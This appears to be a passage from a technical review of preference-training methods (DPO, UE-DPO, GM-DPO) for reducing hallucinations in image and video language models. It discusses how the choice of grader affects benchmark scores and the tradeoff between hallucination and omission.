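ChatGPT also grades the older video tests, although their reference answers don't come from GPT-4V's captions. The gain from DPO holds with three versions of ChatGPT, but the scores vary widely across the versions. The table shows average accuracy on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, with Video-ChatGPT, an earlier video model, as a baseline.

| Version of ChatGPT | Video-ChatGPT | LLaVA-Hound after SFT | LLaVA-Hound after DPO |
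|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 (labelled the training pairs) | 68.87% | 74.83% | 82.03% |
| 0613 (used for the main results) | 58.43% | 62.65% | 70.75% |
| 1106 | 60.96% | 67.76% | 77.61% |

Changing the grader from version 0301 to 0613 lowered Video-ChatGPT's measured accuracy by 10.4 points, more than the 8.1 points that LLaVA-Hound gained from DPO in the main results.

The ranking of all seven models by average accuracy is the same with every version, but the ranking on individual tests can change. Several models have almost the same accuracy on MSRVTT-QA, so LLaVA-Hound's SFT model ranks second on that test with versions 0301 and 1106 but ties for fifth with 0613.

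A comparison is therefore fairly reliable if the same version of the grader scores every model, but not if researchers copy scores from other papers. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-Hound outperforms VLM-RLAIF, the video model trained with PPO, by 80.7% to 76.4% on MSVD-QA. They took VLM-RLAIF's score from its original paper and caution readers about such comparisons. Changing only the grader raised the score of LLaVA-Hound's SFT version on this test from 75.7% to 85.7%, so the gap between the two models doesn't show whether DPO or PPO works better.

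#### The same image model in different papers

Scores for the same image model also vary between papers. LLaVA-RLHF 13B has a hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench of 57% in Sun and colleagues' paper, 62.5% in Yu and colleagues' paper, and 64% in the UE-DPO paper. RLAIF-V 7B has an object hallucination rate of 10.5% in its own paper and 16.0% in the UE-DPO paper. The UE-DPO paper takes most such figures from another team's re-evaluation. Different graders, prompts or generation settings could explain these gaps, so a five-point lead over a number copied from another paper is weak evidence of a better method.

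GPT-4 also seems to miss some errors on MMHal-Bench. It found hallucinations in 37 of Qwen-VL-Chat's 96 answers. On MHumanEval, which adds 50 image descriptions to the same questions, people found hallucinations in 89 of the model's 146 responses. Even if all 50 descriptions contained hallucinations, the other 39 were among the 96 answers, two more than GPT-4 found. The gap is probably larger, since some of the descriptions were presumably accurate. This comparison assumes that both tests used the same or similar answers.

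Human ratings for a test of this size don't cost much. For *LPOI* (2025), annotators received $0.25 per question for choosing which of two responses to an image had fewer hallucinations. At that rate, having three people compare two models on all 146 MHumanEval prompts would cost about $110. Researchers would also need ratings of single responses to measure how often each model hallucinates, because the comparison only shows which one hallucinates less.

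### Fewer errors or fewer details

A model can hallucinate less by saying less. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both hallucinations and omissions in video captions. The benchmark has 500 videos with human-written captions that average 477 words.

GPT-4o compares each sentence of a model's caption with the human caption. A sentence counts as a hallucination unless the human caption supports it, and describing actions in the wrong order adds a small penalty. To measure omissions, GPT-4o checks whether the model's caption supports each sentence of the human one. Both results are percentages of the highest possible penalty.

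Suppose the human caption for the omelette clip has ten sentences. A model writes five sentences, of which three are supported and each matches one sentence in the human caption. Its hallucination cost is 40% and its omission cost is 70%. After training, it writes only two sentences, both correct. Its hallucination cost drops to zero, a perfect result on a test that measures only hallucination, but its omission cost rises to 80%.

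The ARGUS results include one open video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with and without DPO. Its hallucination cost was 59% without DPO and 45% with it, close to GPT-4o's 44%. But the DPO version's omission cost was 85%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest hallucination cost of the 23 models at 41%, had an omission cost of around 60%. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the DPO version leaves out details it is unsure about. We can't conclude from the 85% alone that DPO caused the omissions, because the model may have omitted many details without it.

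Across all the models, hallucination and omission costs tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.65. Better models make fewer errors of both kinds, so developers don't always have to accept more of one to reduce the other. Longer captions didn't have lower omission costs on average, which suggests that some models use the extra words to describe things the human caption doesn't contain.

Like other methods that compare a model's text with a reference caption, ARGUS can count a true detail as a hallucination if the caption omits it, although its long human captions make this less common. People who checked the evaluation agreed with it 91% of the time, and most disagreements were about fine visual details. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with any of four other language models gave very similar rankings, so the results don't seem to depend on GPT-4o grading its own captions.

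#### Whether image models also say less

The evidence for image models is mixed. In the experiments from the previous section, mDPO made Bunny's outputs include fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, but LLaVA 1.5's outputs included slightly more after the same training.

Yu and colleagues created the RefoMB benchmark to measure helpfulness as well as accuracy. GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a description of the image rather than the image itself. The descriptions average 706 words, and people expanded and corrected them in several rounds. People agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts based on these descriptions and 85 of 100 based on MMHal-Bench's shorter reference information. The table shows how often each model beat GPT-4V on 99 questions, first on trustworthiness and then overall.

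| Model | More trustworthy than GPT-4V | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 36.9% | 16.2% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 47.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, its judge | 44.4% | 35.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 44.7% | 18.5% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 58.1% | 28.3% |

Both RLAIF-V models improved overall as well as on trustworthiness, so they didn't reduce hallucination simply by becoming less useful. RLAIF-V 12B was more trustworthy than GPT-4V in most cases, but better overall in only 28.3%. RLAIF-V 7B scored slightly higher than its own judge on trustworthiness, but much lower overall. Preference training on factual accuracy can teach a small model to avoid false claims without making its answers as helpful as a larger model's.

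### Results on newer base models

Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models start with better vision and language abilities. The recent results below rely on automatic grading, so they are weaker evidence than the human ratings of RLAIF-V.

#### Images

The UE-DPO experiments include Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the 5,700 human-corrected pairs, first with ordinary DPO and then with their own method, which changes how much individual words count during training.

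| Measure | No preference training | DPO | UE-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucination | 43.2% | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 49% | 52% | 41% |
| AMBER, descriptions with hallucination | 44.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 90.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

Ordinary DPO halved the hallucination rate on AMBER's image descriptions but didn't help on MMHal-Bench, where three points is about three answers. UE-DPO did better on all three measures of hallucination, so preference data from older models can still help a newer one.

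On yes/no questions, UE-DPO raised the F1 score for questions about things that aren't in the picture from 86.0 to 89.5, but accuracy over all questions fell by almost five points. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's weaker accuracy results to greater caution, because a model that says yes less often also denies more of the things that are there. They don't report how many real objects the models mention in their descriptions, so some of the improvement in the descriptions could also come from the models saying less.

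#### Videos

For video, the structured rewards of Quan and colleagues helped the largest base model least. Averaged over their two hallucination tests, the gain was about four points for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL but less than one for the 32B version. These rewards used no separate judge, so a strong judge might still help a large model. But the results are a reason to doubt that the large gains seen with LLaVA 1.5 would carry over to much better models.

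*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains video models to describe exactly how people move, such as which hand lifts a lid. Its score accounts for omissions by giving 1 point for a correct description of an action, 0.5 for a partly specified one and nothing for a missing one. It deducts 0.5 or 1 point for an error. If a false claim loses 1 point, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. RLAIF-V, by contrast, gives no credit for true claims.

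The team made 125,000 preference pairs without using a judge to label them. Each preferred caption is one that experts had checked, and the rejected caption is a copy with an error added. Their training method, GM-DPO, changes the DPO loss to take account of how serious the error is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[(1+\alpha\,\Delta S)\,\log\sigma(m-\gamma\,\Delta S)\right].$$

Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin between the two captions, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are positive settings. $\Delta S$ is the number of points deducted for the error: 0.5 for omitting which hand someone uses, 1 for omitting the action, 1.5 for naming the wrong hand and 2 for inventing an action. A larger $\Delta S$ gives the pair more weight and requires a wider margin, so the model learns more from an invented action than from a missing one.

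On Qwen3-8B, GM-DPO lowered a weighted hallucination rate by 21.3% relative to ordinary DPO, and the team reports that the captions remained long. Across three base models, GM-DPO's overall score was 2.0 to 3.4 points higher than DPO's, on a scale from −100 to 100. The improvement is modest, but the score penalises false claims without rewarding a model for saying nothing.

The results are averages over three grader models and three training runs, so they depend less on any one grader's biases. One of the graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also wrote some of the rejected captions. If it detects the kinds of invented action in its own captions more easily than other errors, it could score a model that has learned to avoid them too highly. Separate results for the other two graders would show whether this affects the averages.
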